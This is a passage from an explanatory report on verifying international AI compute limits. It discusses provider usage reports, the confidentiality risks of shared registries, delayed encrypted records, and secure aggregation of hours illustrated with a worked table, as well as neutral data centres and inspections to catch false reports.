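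A licensing scheme for known developers could apply the balance only to Providers A, B and C, and leave the search for secret data centres to intelligence agencies. The balance would then be useful even without a complete list of the world's chips, because it would show whether a licensed provider had left a large customer out of its reports.

### What rival states would learn

Reports to a shared registry could help a rival as well as an inspector. A list of chips shows how much computing power a country has and where an enemy could attack that computing power. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes this as less sensitive than information about how the chips are used, and points out that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were. Training code, data and model parameters are far more valuable, because a rival that copied them could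 benefit immediately.

The MIRI draft would give the agency's staff supervised access to all the code and data for a monitored run, and the agency would share information about declared runs with the United States and China. Inspectors couldn't take data or storage devices away, but they could remember what they had seen. For military and other sensitive sites, where a government could most easily hide a secret project, the draft allows more automated checks and less access for foreign inspectors.

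A metered licence could work with much less information, because the registry mainly needs hours. The providers could send only national totals, which would conceal individual customers better than the company-level reports discussed earlier. But if one developer dominates a country's training, the national total reveals almost as much as that developer's own reports. Inspectors also couldn't tell from the totals which provider was responsible for a discrepancy.

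Delaying the release would make the information less useful to competitors. Each day, a provider could send the registry an encrypted record that the provider couldn't later change, then hand over the key six months afterwards. The inspectors could then check the records against the register. By then the example run would have been over for months, so delayed records could support audits and penalties but couldn't be used to stop a developer at its cap.

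Encrypted sums would let a registry learn a total immediately without seeing the separate amounts. In a simple version, each pair of providers agrees on a secret random number, which one adds to its report and the other subtracts. The table shows a week's use by the three providers, in millions of accelerator-hours. The shared random numbers are 5 for A and B, 9 for A and C, and 2 for B and C.

| Provider | Actual use | Random numbers | Report |
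|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.36 | +5 +9 | 17.36 |
| B | 2.52 | –5 +2 | –0.48 |
| C | 0.84 | –9 –2 | –10.16 |
| Total | 6.72 | 0 | 6.72 |

The reports mean nothing individually, but the random numbers cancel in the total, so the registry could subtract 6.72 million hours from the licence without knowing that half of the work was at A. If one provider failed to report, its random numbers wouldn't cancel and the total would be useless until that provider reported. A real system would choose the random numbers from a much larger range.

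Revealing only a combined total wouldn't protect two rival states from each other. If the United States knew the total for itself and China, it could subtract its own use and find China's. The two governments would need a calculation that revealed only whether each country's unexplained hours were below an agreed limit.

They could run that calculation in what the UN Scientific Advisory Board calls a neutral data centre, which both would have helped to build and guard. One side could supply the machines and check that they ran the agreed program, while the other controlled what information left the building. Secure chips could do something similar without a shared building, but the Board doubts that they would keep secrets from every state. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities in 2024 in its own and AMD's versions of this technology, according to *Verifying International Agreements on AI*.

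Secrecy also makes false reports harder to notice. If Provider C entered 0.04 million hours instead of 0.84 million, the encrypted sum would correctly add the reported numbers but understate the chips' actual use by 0.8 million hours. Inspectors would still need to visit a random sample of providers, open their records for a few days and compare them with the machines.
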